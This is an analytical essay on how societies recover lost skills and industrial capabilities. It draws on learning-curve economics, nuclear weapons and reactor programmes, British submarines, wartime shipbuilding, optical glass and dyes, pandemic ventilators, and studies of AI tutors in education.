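A skill is also easier to recover if the result need not be exact. A banister rail worked well as an electrode, and a revived language is still usable if its speakers have a slightly foreign accent. Fogbank, however, had to match a design that the United States had proved in nuclear tests. The country stopped those tests in 1992, so the engineers had to reproduce even the faults in the original. Surviving examples make up for bad instructions, as they did with concrete. Instructions written to train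 a successor are more useful than a paper written to claim a discovery. Software that can search millions of pages would help people find such instructions if they exist.

Above all, the people who succeeded in reviving lost skills could draw on related ones. Baird had linguists and related languages that were still spoken, and Masic's team had modern chemistry. A society that lost one skill and kept the rest would usually be in the same position. If people had handed over most kinds of skilled work at about the same time, they would have to recover the related skills too, which none of the revivals from documents had to do.

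By these standards, much of mathematics and accounting is a good candidate for recovery from books. Surgery and running a nuclear reactor are poor candidates, because a beginner working alone cannot safely learn the signs of trouble by trial and error.

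## Rebuilding industrial capabilities after a long gap

Knowing how to run a reactor is not enough to build one. Construction takes welders, designers who know what a welder can reach, factories with big enough presses, inspectors who can recognise a bad weld, and managers who can get hundreds of firms to deliver in the right order. Each person may know only their own part, so the ability to build belongs to the organisation or to a network of firms. A country can lose that ability while many of these people are still working, if they have changed employers and no longer work together.

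### How organisations learn and forget

Factories usually get better at making something as they make more of it. In many industries the cost of each unit roughly follows a learning curve:

cost = a·x^(−b)

Here x is the number of units made so far, a is the hours of labour needed for the first one, and b sets how fast the hours per unit fall. On an 80% curve, each doubling of total output cuts the hours per unit by a fifth, so b is about 0.32. If the first aircraft takes 100,000 hours of labour, the second takes 80,000, the fourth 64,000 and the hundredth about 23,000.

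In this equation costs can never rise again, so a factory that closed for thirty years would restart exactly where it left off. To allow for organisational forgetting, economists replace total output with a stock of experience, E, that fades over time:

E(t) = δE(t−1) + q(t)

Here q(t) is output in month t, and δ is the share of experience that survives from one month to the next. If δ is 1, no experience is lost and E is total output.

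*The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (Argote, Beckman and Epple, 1990) estimates how much experience American shipyards retained while building Liberty ships, standard cargo vessels of the Second World War. About 75% carried over from one month to the next, which would leave only 3% after a year without production. If hours per ship fall by 20% each time experience doubles, a yard that had stopped for a year would need about three times as many hours per ship as before. Yards that opened later were more productive from the start, apparently because they had learned from the earlier ones, but once they were running they gained nothing measurable from each other.

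The economist Lanier Benkard found slower forgetting in a 2000 study of the Lockheed TriStar, a wide-bodied airliner. Orders collapsed in the mid-1970s, and the hours needed to build each aircraft rose instead of falling as they would on an ordinary learning curve. Benkard estimated that Lockheed lost about 39% of its experience in a year, which means a monthly retention rate (δ) of about 0.96. On an 80% curve, a year's stoppage would then raise costs by 17%. Lockheed also switched to a new version of the aircraft, and only some of its workers' experience with the old one carried over.

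Other economists doubt that organisations forget this much. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, went back to records in the US National Archives and found rates of forgetting that were far lower and "may well be zero." The new data allowed for the mix of ships, among other things. A yard that switches to a more complicated ship needs more hours to build it, which looks like forgetting to anyone who doesn't know about the switch. *Organizational and individual learning and forgetting*, which uses data from inside a firm, also concludes that missing variables can produce large forgetting rates that aren't real. Estimates for the same wartime yards range from losing nearly everything within a year to losing nothing.

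These cases provide little evidence about long gaps, because the shipyards were busy throughout the war and Lockheed never closed its production line. Applying Benkard's rate of forgetting to a ten-year gap goes far beyond the data, but at that rate the experience gained from building 100 aircraft would shrink to the equivalent of less than one.

More encouragingly, the equation also implies that an organisation that forgets quickly has less to rebuild, because it never accumulated much experience. At a steady rate of output, E settles at q/(1 − δ). With δ at 0.75, that is four months' production, and a yard that had forgotten everything would regain 90% of its former experience within about eight months of returning to full output. With δ at 0.96, it is 25 months' production, and regaining 90% takes nearly five years. However, the calculation starts when the yard is again producing at its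 old rate. When governments have restarted industries after long gaps, much of the delay has come before that point.

### Restarting missile and plutonium production

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States sent Ukraine large numbers of Stingers, shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles which the US military had not bought for nearly twenty years. To make more, Raytheon, the manufacturer, brought back retired engineers in their seventies to teach new employees and took old test equipment out of storage. Some electronic parts were no longer sold, so engineers had to redesign part of the missile's guidance system. In 2023, Raytheon expected to deliver missiles ordered in May 2022 in 2026, about four years after the order, even though retired engineers had been easy to find and willing to help.

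The United States has gone even longer, more than 35 years, without large-scale production of pits, the plutonium cores of thermonuclear weapons. The Rocky Flats plant near Denver made pits in large numbers until 1989, when it stopped after an investigation into environmental crimes. Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico made about thirty more between 2007 and the early 2010s.

Congress required at least 10 pits for the stockpile in fiscal year 2024, 20 in 2025 and 30 in 2026, according to the Washington Times (2025). The newspaper reports that the NNSA, which had to relearn how to make Fogbank, would not say whether it had met these targets. The NNSA approved its first new pit for the stockpile in October 2024, just after fiscal year 2024 ended. In April 2026 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, told Congress that Los Alamos had "just begun" pit production, according to Salem (2026),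 in *EnergySec*. If so, the laboratory probably missed the first two targets by a wide margin. The government was still aiming for 80 pits a year by 2030.

Under the original plan, a second plant at Savannah River in South Carolina was to make 50 of those 80. In 2021 the NNSA expected that plant to cost between $6.9 billion and $11.1 billion. The Arms Control Association's *NNSA Charts Buildup as Delays Mount* puts the latest official estimate at more than $22 billion, with completion in September 2035.

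Lost skill is hard to find in the official explanations for delays and cost overruns. GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026) reviewed 28 large NNSA construction projects, only a few of them for pits. The 16 with approved budgets were a combined $4.8 billion over budget and 30 years behind schedule, compared with $2.1 billion and nine years in 2023. GAO blamed poor management by contractors, poor work by suppliers, and rising prices. Two buildings at a uranium plant in Tennessee accounted for about 80% of the excess cost.

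The Arms Control Association reports that GAO attributed delays in installing equipment at Los Alamos partly to a decision to put resources into finishing the first pit. Another cause was difficulty buying gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers handle plutonium through built-in gloves. That difficulty is the clearest sign of a lost industrial capability, since suppliers have little reason to stay in a market with hardly any orders.

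Outsiders can't easily tell which step is delaying the programme, and the NNSA may not be able to either. According to Defense Daily, GAO found that the agency's 2021 schedule left out some of the work needed to reach 80 pits a year. GAO had asked for a complete schedule in 2020, and Breaking Defense's *Costs and delays on NNSA construction projects more than doubled since 2023* (2026) lists that request among those still open. As of April 2026, the agency also had no estimate of the programme's lifetime cost that met GAO's standards. Without a full schedule, an auditor can't say whether training more workers would bring the date forward or whether those workers would have to wait for a building to be finished.

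### Britain's Astute submarines

The evidence on skill is much better for the Astute class, Britain's current nuclear-powered attack submarines. In a 2011 study for the Ministry of Defence, the American research organisation RAND interviewed people who had worked on the programme and tried to explain why it had gone wrong.

The shipyard at Barrow, in north-west England, laid the keel of its last Vanguard-class submarine in February 1993 and the keel of HMS Astute in January 2001. The gap in design work was longer, nearly twenty years. Barrow's workforce fell from more than 13,000 to about 3,000. Building surface ships kept some people employed, but these ships were far simpler than a nuclear submarine and needed some of the same designers. Many suppliers had left the business when orders stopped, so parts that the designers had planned to reuse were no longer available.

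In 1997 the ministry signed a £2.4 billion contract with GEC Marconi for the first three boats. By 2009 the expected cost was 53% above the original price, and the first boat was 57 months late.

RAND gives several examples of missing know-how. Barrow's craftsmen were used to drawings with little detail and filled in the rest from years of experience. The new design software produced drawings that set out each step, and the workers needed time to get used to them, as did the designers to adapt them to the work. The yard also had trouble with testing. It had not tested the first boat of a new class for about 17 years and did not foresee how hard this would be. In September 2007, three months after the launch, an oil pump failed and damaged two turbine generators.

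Britain solved part of the problem with help from Electric Boat, an American submarine builder. In 2003 the ministry arranged for about 100 of the company's designers and managers to work on the design. About a dozen worked at Barrow, and the others sent drawings from the United States over a secure link. The group got the software working properly and showed the yard how to fit out sections of hull upright before joining them. An Electric Boat employee eventually took charge of the whole project at Barrow. The design began to progress, which RAND attributes partly to this help and partly to the contractor's growing experience and the ministry's closer involvement.

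Electric Boat had this expertise because the United States had kept designing submarines after the Cold War. Britain was also fortunate to have an ally willing to share such designers, as few governments would. Even with this help, Astute did not enter service until seven years after the Americans arrived.

RAND calls the gap a big contributor to the programme's problems, but it also describes many bad decisions that an experienced workforce could not have made up for. GEC Marconi, which had never designed a submarine, won the contract with a price that the ministry then pushed down further, partly by cutting the reserve for unexpected problems from £451 million to £133 million. The contract paid the yard for the amount of pipe and cable it installed, so workers installed them before the design was finished and later had to remove some. The design software increased costs, although everyone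 had expected it to save money.

Some of the skill that seemed lost was still in Barrow. GEC Marconi based its design team in Farnborough, near London, without the shipyard designers who had worked on the Vanguard class. The yard had belonged to a rival bidder, and although GEC Marconi bought it during the competition, the two bidding teams had to stay apart until one had won. When the yard's staff finally saw the winning bid, they realised that GEC Marconi's team had not understood how hard the job would be. The ministry had meanwhile cut its own staff at Barrow from about 50 to four, so it had little chance of noticing the problem.

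If lost skill had been the main problem, the later boats should have been built much faster, but they took longer. Astute took about nine and a half years from keel to commissioning, the fifth boat, Anson, almost eleven, and the sixth, Agamemnon, more than twelve. These times are weaker evidence than they look, because the ministry deliberately slowed the work, partly so that Barrow would not face another gap before the next class. The hours of labour in each boat would be a better guide to how much the yard had relearned.

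### Reactors at Flamanville and Vogtle

France built most of its nuclear power stations in the 1970s and 1980s. Électricité de France (EDF), the state-controlled utility, started building the last series between January 1984 and April 1991, and did not pour the first concrete for another reactor until December 2007, at Flamanville in Normandy. That reactor, Flamanville 3, was France's first EPR, a larger and more complicated Franco-German design. One reason for building it was to maintain the industry's skills until the old reactors needed replacing in the 2020s.

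EDF expected the work to take 54 months and cost €3.3 billion. The reactor began supplying electricity in December 2024, after 204 months. EDF's last estimate of the construction cost was €13.2 billion in 2015 prices, and in 2025 France's Court of Auditors estimated the full cost at €23.7 billion in 2023 prices, including financing.

The most detailed explanation is *La construction de l'EPR de Flamanville* (Folz, 2019), the report of an investigation that EDF requested from Jean-Martin Folz, a former head of the carmaker PSA. Folz describes a general loss of skills. EDF had become worse at managing very large building sites, and some of its design offices had lost touch with industry and wrote specifications that nobody could meet. A factory that made major components had been short of work for years, and its know-how had badly deteriorated.

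Welding was the worst problem. In 2010 the manufacturer found defects in 80% of a set of welds on the lid of the reactor vessel. The welds on the brackets for a large overhead crane were also faulty, which delayed the project by more than a year. These were ordinary structural welds, and inspectors had already passed them. Folz writes that the inspectors were often so busy with paperwork that they lost sight of the manual work they were supposed to be checking. Losing good inspectors is harder to notice than losing welders, and a country may not realise it has happened until the welds fail.

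The French nuclear regulator, ASN, had warned at the end of 2018 that the industry needed to maintain its key skills. Nuclear Engineering International reports that when Folz's findings came out, the government gave EDF a month to produce a plan to address skills shortages. EDF and other companies later opened a welding school near Flamanville.

Folz gives other causes at least as much space. The project had no full-time director until 2015. When work started, managers believed that 40% of the engineering was done and that three million hours remained, but the total eventually went well past 20 million. The designers made about 4,500 changes. New French rules on nuclear pressure equipment took effect as the project was starting, and the industry and the regulator disagreed for years about how to interpret them. Some suppliers also refused to recruit or invest as much as EDF wanted because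 they saw no further orders coming. They might have made the same choice even with a highly skilled workforce.

The American experience was similar. At Vogtle, in Georgia, a group of utilities built two AP1000 reactors designed by Westinghouse. These were the first reactors that any American utility had both started and finished since the 1970s. The owners expected them to cost about $14 billion and to be running by 2017, but they cost about $35 billion, and the second didn't enter service until April 2024. Westinghouse went bankrupt during construction. A Louisiana factory that was supposed to save time by prefabricating large sections struggled with welding and quality records. But the builders had also started before the detailed design was finished, and they faced late design changes, including some to make the building withstand an aircraft crash.

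Work on Vogtle's second new reactor went more smoothly than on the first, which is consistent with a learning curve. But when it was finished, no American utility had started another large reactor, so the thousands of people who had just learned how to build one had to find other work.

### How much of the delay comes from lost skill

Overruns are a poor measure of lost skill because they depend on the original plan. Folz calls EDF's estimates for Flamanville unrealistic at best. Paluel 1, the first of an earlier series, took 100 months when EDF had every reason to hurry. Chooz B1, the first of the series immediately before Flamanville, took 142 months just to reach fuel loading, at a time when France had more generating capacity than it needed. If EDF had matched those times at Flamanville, with its old skills intact, it would still have finished 46 to 88 months late. The actual delay was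 150 months, so about 30% to 60% of it was built into the original plan.

A fairer test is to compare countries that built the same reactor. China had been building reactors steadily for about twenty years and still had plenty of qualified welders.

| Reactor | Design | Had its builders kept building reactors? | Months from first concrete to service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taishan 1, China | EPR | Yes | 110 |
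| Flamanville 3, France | EPR | No | 204 (to first electricity) |
| Olkiluoto 3, Finland | EPR | No | 210 |
| Sanmen 1, China | AP1000 | Yes | 113 |
| Vogtle 3, United States | AP1000 | No | 124 |

China had no gap in reactor building, but its builders also ran late. Taishan 1 took more than twice the 52 months they had expected, and the station's two reactors cost about 60% more than planned.

Flamanville took 94 months longer than Taishan 1, and lost skill can't account for all of that. Folz points out that the Chinese builders started almost two years later and learned from mistakes in France and Finland. They had much more space and were building two reactors side by side, so they could take a part from the second whenever the first needed one urgently. The project's managers were on site from the beginning and stayed throughout. Folz considers this more important than the site's other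 advantages, and it has little to do with whether a country has stopped building reactors.

The construction times of the two AP1000s differ by only 11 months, but this comparison probably understates the effect of the long American gap. Vogtle started four years after Sanmen and could learn from it, and Sanmen lost time waiting for cooling pumps from an American supplier that had trouble making them. The true effect of a gap on construction time could plausibly be anywhere between the results of the two comparisons, from about one year to nearly eight.

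EDF also tried to break down Flamanville's extra cost by cause, using the estimate that stood until 2018, with separate breakdowns for construction contracts and engineering. Combining the two gives roughly these shares of an overrun of about €7.2 billion.

| Cause | Share of extra cost (%) |
|---|---|
| More material and work than planned | 33 |
| New or reinterpreted rules | 14 |
| Consequences of delay | 22 |
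| Mishaps and the problems of a first-of-a-kind reactor | 31 |

Lost skill is not one of these categories, and Folz warns that the division is imprecise and sometimes arbitrary. Experienced builders would still have needed the extra concrete and had to follow the new rules, so nearly half of the overrun has little to do with how well people worked. Experienced planners might have predicted these costs but could not have avoided them. The last two categories, which make up 53% of the overrun, include bad welds and their repair, but also a fatal accident that stopped work for two months and problems that anyone building a new design would have met. Attributing more than half of the overrun to lost skill would be hard to defend. About a quarter seems more reasonable, although that is a guess. There is no such breakdown for Astute, and there is too little evidence on plutonium pits even to guess.

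This makes lost skill seem less important than people often suggest when they cite these projects, but recovery is still slow. While an industry is shut down, its buildings decay, its suppliers close or turn to other work, and the law changes, so restarting it takes years even if the workers remember everything. A government could suspend some of the rules in an emergency, but it would still need to replace the suppliers that had closed.

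A country can avoid these problems by continuing to build, but that can be very expensive. France had so much generating capacity in the late 1990s that EDF waited four years before putting a working reactor at Chooz into full commercial service. To keep its welders in practice, France would have had to build more reactors it did not need. RAND does not recommend avoiding every gap in submarine building either, but it criticizes the ministry and the contractor for agreeing a price and schedule that did not allow for the cost of rebuilding the workforce.

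## How much urgency and money speed up learning

France and the United States relearned how to build reactors while their older power stations kept running, and the US Navy brought back the sextant while satellite navigation still worked. An optimist can fairly object that these programmes only show how people relearn skills when they have time to spare. A government at war can spend as much as it needs, waive its own rules and put a million people to work on one problem.

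### Liberty ships

American shipyards employed only 49,000 people in April 1933. Navy orders revived them during the 1930s, and the war then made them grow much faster. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wartime Employment, Production, and Conditions of Work in Shipyards*, they had 168,000 workers in June 1940 and more than 1.7 million in December 1943, so the workforce doubled about once a year. Yards on the Pacific coast grew from 18,400 workers to 592,900 in three and a half years. Even if every pre-war worker there had stayed, newcomers would have outnumbered them 31 to one.

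Many of the newcomers built Liberty ships to replace the cargo vessels that German submarines were sinking. American yards delivered about 2,700 Liberty ships in four years. Henry Kaiser, whose yards built a third of them, came from construction and had no expertise in shipbuilding, according to *The Ships That Broke Hitler's Blockade* in Invention & Technology.

The yards managed this by dividing the work into small jobs that a beginner could learn in weeks, rather than teaching each recruit the whole trade. The yard at South Portland, Maine, paid recruits to attend thirty-day courses, according to the Historical Marker Project's *The Work Force*, and more than 3,700 women worked there, many of them as welders. Crews assembled large sections of hull on the ground and lifted them into place by crane. This let more people work on a ship at the same time, and welders could do more of their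 work looking down at a flat seam, which is much easier than welding overhead.

Foremen also had to teach. Training Within Industry, a federal programme, ran a ten-hour course that taught supervisors to break a job into steps, demonstrate it, watch the trainee try it and correct mistakes. Its booklet *More Production Through Training* lists guides to particular trades, including one on training arc welders in a shipyard.

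The yards soon needed far less labour for each ship. At Calship, in Los Angeles, the first Liberty ship took 1.73 million hours of work, and the fastest, three years later, took 406,000, according to ATD (2005). Those figures compare one yard's first ship with its best. Across the whole programme, the hours per ship fell by 55% between December 1941 and December 1944. SS John W. Brown's *The Yards That Built Liberty Ships* reports that the Robert E. Peary went from keel laying to launch in less than five days. This is the best-known record, but it is a poorer guide to the yards' improvement because workers had put together much of the ship before the keel was laid.

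Economists long treated these figures as a classic example of learning by doing. Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, used wartime records of the yards' spending on equipment and the quality of their ships. If a yard adds cranes and workshops while its workers gain experience, both reduce the hours per ship, so omitting the equipment overstates the effect of experience. Thompson found that including the equipment changed the estimates of learning, and that the yards had achieved some of their gains by sacrificing quality. Several wartime ships developed serious cracks, and two Liberty ships sank after breaking up in heavy weather. Naval Gazing's *Liberty Ships Part 3* attributes these failures mainly to design flaws, together with poor welding.

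A good deal of learning probably remains after these corrections. If new equipment accounted for half of the proportional improvement, experience and other causes would still have cut the hours per ship by about a third. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also reported that the yards delivered slightly more merchant ships in 1944 than in 1943, and about 30% more naval tonnage, while losing 268,000 workers. It attributed this largely to experience in repeatedly building the same types of ship. Yards that switched from Liberty ships to the newer Victory ships couldn't keep making such savings, though this was partly because they had to rebuild their slipways.

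Shipbuilding was also an unusually good case. *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, an article in the Economic History Review, finds that in manufacturing as a whole, output for a given amount of labour and capital fell by 3.7% a year between 1941 and 1944. It argues that the emphasis on wartime learning has hidden the harm done by sudden changes. Factories that had to switch to unfamiliar products could easily have lost more from the change than they gained from practice.

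The shipbuilders drew on existing skills and industry. They adapted a British cargo ship with an old-fashioned steam engine that many factories could build. Todd Shipyards, an established company, was Kaiser's partner in the first new yards, and Kaiser's managers and foremen had already organised thousands of workers on dams. The country's steelworks and machine-tool makers were the largest in the world. The shipyard workforce had also more than tripled between 1933 and 1940, when the rush began.

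The Liberty ships' simple design mattered at least as much as the extra workers. *Ships for Freedom*, a government booklet from about 1941, predicted that yards would complete emergency cargo ships in four to six months but warned that nobody could build a battleship quickly. Its example, the North Carolina, took about three and a half years. Liberty ships were slow and were meant to last only five years, though many lasted much longer.

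Workers who learn one step of a trade in thirty days have not learned the whole trade. When the war ended, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Opportunities for Welders* (1945) predicted especially poor job prospects for welders without broad training or experience. Their narrow training hardly mattered while the shipyards needed thousands of identical seams and had enough experienced people to plan and inspect the work. It would matter much more in a job such as surgery, where one person needs most of the skills.

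### Optical glass in the First World War

Rangefinders, gunsights and periscopes need glass clear and even enough that light doesn't bend where it shouldn't. Before 1914, about 60% of Britain's optical glass came from Jena in Germany, 30% from a Paris firm and 10% from Chance Brothers, a British company, according to Optics & Photonics News' *The British Glass Scramble*. A year into the war, the British government was worried enough to negotiate secretly with Germany for optical instruments. It then paid Chance Brothers to expand. Optics & Photonics News' *How the Great War Changed the Optics Industry* describes the company's optical-glass business as impressive by the end of the war, when Britain was making more than it needed and could supply its allies.

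The American effort looks even faster in The Mentor's *American Optical Glass*, a magazine article of the period, which wrongly claims that the country had not made an ounce of optical glass before the war, and says it was making twenty tons a month before the war ended. American companies had tried to make it since the 1890s, and Bausch & Lomb, in Rochester, New York, had been producing some since 1912. An account reproduced on the website Glassian describes three years of research there, with many temporary failures, before the company had high-grade glass.

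When the United States entered World War I in April 1917, a government survey found that only Bausch & Lomb could make good optical glass in quantity. The company had been struggling with the problem for five years. The Carnegie Institution's Geophysical Laboratory sent 13 chemists to the plant under F. E. Wright, who took charge of production until May 1918. The chemists' ordinary research happened to involve molten silicates, the family of materials that includes most rocks and most glass, so they already had relevant experience.

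Other American firms faced the same wartime demand and could also get government help, but they had no comparable head start. Carnegie Science's *The Optical Glass Rivalry* reports that they made less than 3% of the almost 700,000 pounds of optical glass that the country produced during the war. The figure comes from a letter that Carnegie's president wrote in a dispute over who deserved the credit. The government had also concentrated its help on the plant most likely to succeed, so experience doesn't explain the whole difference. But if the United States had started with only these other firms in April 1917, it would have been very short of gunsights. Counting from 1912, the Americans took about six years to reach twenty tons a month.

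In *The Manufacture of Optical Glass and of Optical Systems*, Wright (1921) later described the process for the Army, from the purity of the sand to the measurement of furnace temperatures. One problem was that molten glass slowly dissolves the clay pot holding it and picks up impurities. Glassmakers could fully inspect the glass only after it had cooled, which took days. With more furnaces they could try more recipes at once, but they still had to wait for each melt to cool before they could learn from it.

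### American dyes and the German patents

American textile mills depended on German dyes until the First World War cut off supplies in 1915. In October 1917 Congress allowed American companies to use enemy-owned patents, and a week before the war ended it authorised the government to confiscate them. The Cato Institute's *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention?* counts 4,706 confiscated patents, of which American companies licensed 1,246. According to The Saturday Evening Post's *The Colors of War* (2026), A. Mitchell Palmer, who ran the seizures, valued the dye patents most for the scientific talent and know-how they represented.

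DuPont, which had grown rich making explosives, was one of the companies that tried to use them. It also owned translations of parts of a leading German reference work on dyes, according to the catalogue entry for Hagley's *Color Studies*. DuPont still struggled, despite having money, chemical plants, patents and the scientific literature. It hired chemists from Germany, where the authorities issued warrants for their arrest.

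In a newspaper report, *German Dye Tricks Baffle Americans*, DuPont defended itself by saying that many of the patents were incomplete or misleading, and so craftily worded that only a German chemist could put them into practice. It had an obvious motive for saying this, because it was denying that it had hired the men for their trade secrets. But it also said that American chemists had already solved so many problems that about all it still needed from Germany was workers with manufacturing experience. DuPont's account fits Collins's finding that written accounts alone weren't enough to build a laser. It is also chemically plausible, because a reaction that is easy to control in a flask can overheat in a vat, which loses heat much more slowly for its size.

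The Chemical Foundation, which took over the patents and licensed them to American companies, attributed Germany's lead to its manufacturers' close ties with university professors and their large numbers of highly trained chemists, who worked for low pay because they competed for jobs. No government could seize these advantages. Together the chemists had carried out an enormous number of experiments. A patent describes an experiment that succeeded, but a newcomer may have to repeat many of the failed ones to find out why it worked.

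DuPont eventually succeeded with help from British and German experts, according to LearnChemE. The German patents also helped, but more slowly. Moser and Voena (2012), in *Compulsory Licensing*, compared nearly 200,000 chemical inventions and estimated that licensing the patents raised American invention by at least 20% in the long run. They counted inventions, so this doesn't show how soon a company could produce a reliable dye. A country that already has capable chemists can learn a great deal from foreign patents over ten or twenty years, but its mills would be without dye in the meantime.

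### Ventilators in 2020

In early March 2020, British planners feared that covid patients might need up to 90,000 beds with ventilators, while hospitals in England had at most about 7,400 ventilators. On 16 March the government asked manufacturers for help. It received more than 5,000 offers and eventually supported 17 teams, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into how government increased the number of ventilators* (2020).

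The programme had produced about 200 ventilators by the peak of the first wave in mid-April, and 12,300 by the end of June. This was fast for factories that mostly made cars and aircraft, but if the worst forecast had come true, almost all the machines would have arrived too late. Hospitals avoided a shortage because demand was far lower than planners had feared.

The government eventually ordered four designs, all based on existing machines. Most of the ventilators were modified versions of an anaesthesia machine from Penlon, a specialist company. A group of large manufacturers greatly expanded its production. Derek Hill, who had advised some of the teams, told the Science Media Centre that expanding production of existing designs had worked better than commissioning new ones from teams that were "very talented, but inexperienced in ventilators." Officials believed that five new products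 could have met the standard with more time, but by May the country no longer needed them.

The regulator said approval would normally take 18 to 24 months, but it gave emergency approval to some ventilator designs within weeks. However, it couldn't know in advance what doctors would learn about covid. The first specification, published on 14 March, asked for a very basic machine that would keep patients alive. By the final version on 10 April, doctors had more experience of the disease and the regulator wanted more sophisticated features, so a team that had rushed to build the simplest possible ventilator could find that hospitals now wanted a better one.

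Only about 2,150 of the new machines had gone to British hospitals by mid-September. This is not a good measure of their quality, because most of the others were in storage as a reserve. The government also bought 750 ready-made transport ventilators, which were a clearer failure because doctors were not comfortable using them in intensive care.

The American programme was much larger. The government ordered 198,890 ventilators for about $2.9 billion, though it later cut the order to around 130,000. Branson, Dichter and colleagues judged in *The US Strategic National Stockpile Ventilators in Coronavirus Disease 2019* that at least 58,000 of the machines in the original order could support the most severely ill patients, and that another 75,000 would suit other patients or uses. A count of machines doesn't reflect these differences in capability. General Motors, for example, worked with the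 specialist company Ventec on a full-function ventilator, while Ford worked with General Electric and Airon on a model better suited to moving patients between hospitals or to milder cases.

Hospitals also needed staff who could use the ventilators. New York City received about 2,500 from the national stockpile, mostly an older portable model that intensive-care staff didn't normally use. Each came with a manual and a training video, but doctors and respiratory therapists had no time for training and learned on the job. The machines lacked the graphs that staff relied on to judge a patient's breathing, some arrived without the right hoses, and their alarms went off constantly. Branson and colleagues still conclude that these ventilators closed the gap in the city's supply. Planners eventually realised that their most serious shortage was of staff who knew how to ventilate a patient, which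 making more machines couldn't fix.

### Work that more people can and cannot speed up

Urgency helps most when people can divide the work. Suppose that S is the time taken by steps that have to follow one another, P is the time that the rest would take with normal staffing, and a government multiplies the staff by n. If the extra people are as productive as the first ones, the total time is

T = S + P/n

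A recovery that would take ten years in peacetime might consist of three years of steps that must be done in order and seven years of work that can be divided among more people. Ten times the staff would finish in 3.7 years. A hundred times the staff would finish in just under 3.1 years, so the second tenfold increase would save less than eight months. Computer scientists use the same reasoning, called Amdahl's law, to work out how much faster a program can run on more processors.

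A simpler design reduces both S and P. Splitting a trade into small jobs turns some of S into P, because a yard can train a thousand welders at once instead of waiting years for each one to become an all-round shipbuilder. Supervised experience is harder to divide, because ten trainees with a month's practice each don't have the skill of one person with ten months' practice. Testing often can't start until a product is finished, and a production line can't start until its tools are made. Hiring more inspectors doesn't speed up the discovery of faults that appear only after months of use, like some of the cracks in Liberty ships.

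Money can make some of these steps overlap. The British government paid for ventilator parts and factory space before it knew which designs would pass. Because it didn't wait, it spent £113 million on designs, parts and capacity for machines it never bought. Overlap can also create extra work. On the Astute submarines, workers had to remove pipes they had installed too early.

Backing many attempts at once also improves the odds. If each of 17 designs had an independent one-in-five chance of being ready in time, there would be a 98% chance that at least one was. In practice, the teams that started with an existing machine were far ahead, so the chances were neither equal nor independent. Adding more teams without an existing machine would have helped much less than this calculation implies.

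The table lists what people already had when each effort began, and what money could not easily hurry.

| Effort | Already available | Slowest to obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Liberty ships | A British design, established shipbuilders, steelworks, machine tools, experienced foremen and a growing workforce | Evidence of how the ships held up at sea |
| British optical glass | Chance Brothers, which already made a tenth of the supply | Larger output of reliable glass |
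| American optical glass | Bausch & Lomb's five years of work, and chemists who knew molten silicates | Results from successive melts |
| American dyes | Chemical plants, American chemists, seized patents and German publications | Experience of making dyes in a factory, partly supplied by foreign experts |
| Ventilators | Existing designs, specialist makers, and car and aircraft factories | Testing, and staff who could treat patients |

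All of these cases involved expanding or adapting a skill that had not completely disappeared. DuPont, for example, could hire experts only because Germany had trained them. The cases are therefore better evidence of how fast a society can increase the number of practitioners when a few remain than of what it could do with none.

Even so, peacetime training times probably exaggerate how long some skills would take to learn in an emergency. An American surgical resident who performs the required 850 operations over five years averages just over three a week. At ten a week, they would take about twenty months. A hospital in an emergency could arrange that if it had enough patients and supervisors, but the new surgeons would have much less time to see which of their patients came back with complications.

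## What AI tutors can and cannot teach

A shortage of teachers limits how quickly people can recover many skills. A hospital that trained surgeons faster, for example, would need more surgeons with the experience to supervise them. AI tutors could ease this shortage because one program can work with many learners at once. Researchers have tested AI tutors in dozens of trials, mostly in schools and universities.

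### How tutoring speeds up learning

Suppose a trainee navigator measures the height of the sun's lower edge and calculates a position line that is 32 nautical miles out. A book of exercises gives the right answer but doesn't explain the error. A good tutor might recognise that the trainee has probably subtracted a correction that should have been added. The almanac gives the position of the sun's centre, so a measurement of the lower edge needs about 16 minutes of arc added, which is worth 16 miles. The tutor could ask which edge the trainee measured, let them correct the calculation, and then set a problem that uses the upper edge. If the trainee solves that easily, the tutor can move on to measuring stars.

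With a tutor, a trainee spends less time hunting for mistakes and practising what they already know. De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025), in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, cite a 1984 study by Benjamin Bloom in which pupils with a personal tutor outperformed ordinary classes by two standard deviations, enough to lift an average pupil above about 98% of the class. Later research found much smaller gains. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, put the average gain from structured human tutoring at 0.29 standard deviations, which would lift an average pupil above about 61% of the class. They calculate an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations across 14 earlier experiments on learning with AI.

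A chatbot that can explain a trainee navigator's mistake can usually also calculate the ship's position, and the trainee will learn little by copying its answer. Contractor and Reyes model this conflict using a student who has to read about a topic and write an essay on it. AI makes each minute of reading more productive, because the student can ask for explanations. But if AI writes the essay, the student's own work no longer improves it, so the student puts less effort into both reading and writing. AI can therefore increase or reduce learning, depending on which effect is larger.

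Hamsa Bastani and colleagues compared two kinds of AI help at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes practised mathematics in four 90-minute sessions. Some had only their textbooks and notes, others had an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, and the rest had a version that gave hints designed by teachers without revealing the answers.

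During practice sessions, pupils with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more problems correctly than those with textbooks, and pupils with the guided version solved 127% more. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that in a later exam without AI, the ordinary chatbot group scored 17% lower than pupils who had practised without AI, and the guided group did no better than those pupils. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) notes that the guided tutor avoided the harm, but the study did not show that it taught better than conventional practice.

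A tutor should sometimes give answers. In an experiment by Cao and colleagues with 199 American college students, those who got the answer and an explanation straight away did better on a later test than those who first had to work through hints. Hints can waste time if a short explanation would do. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that steered learners towards using AI for understanding. Four raised later test scores, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations, and two did not.

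### The strongest results for AI tutors

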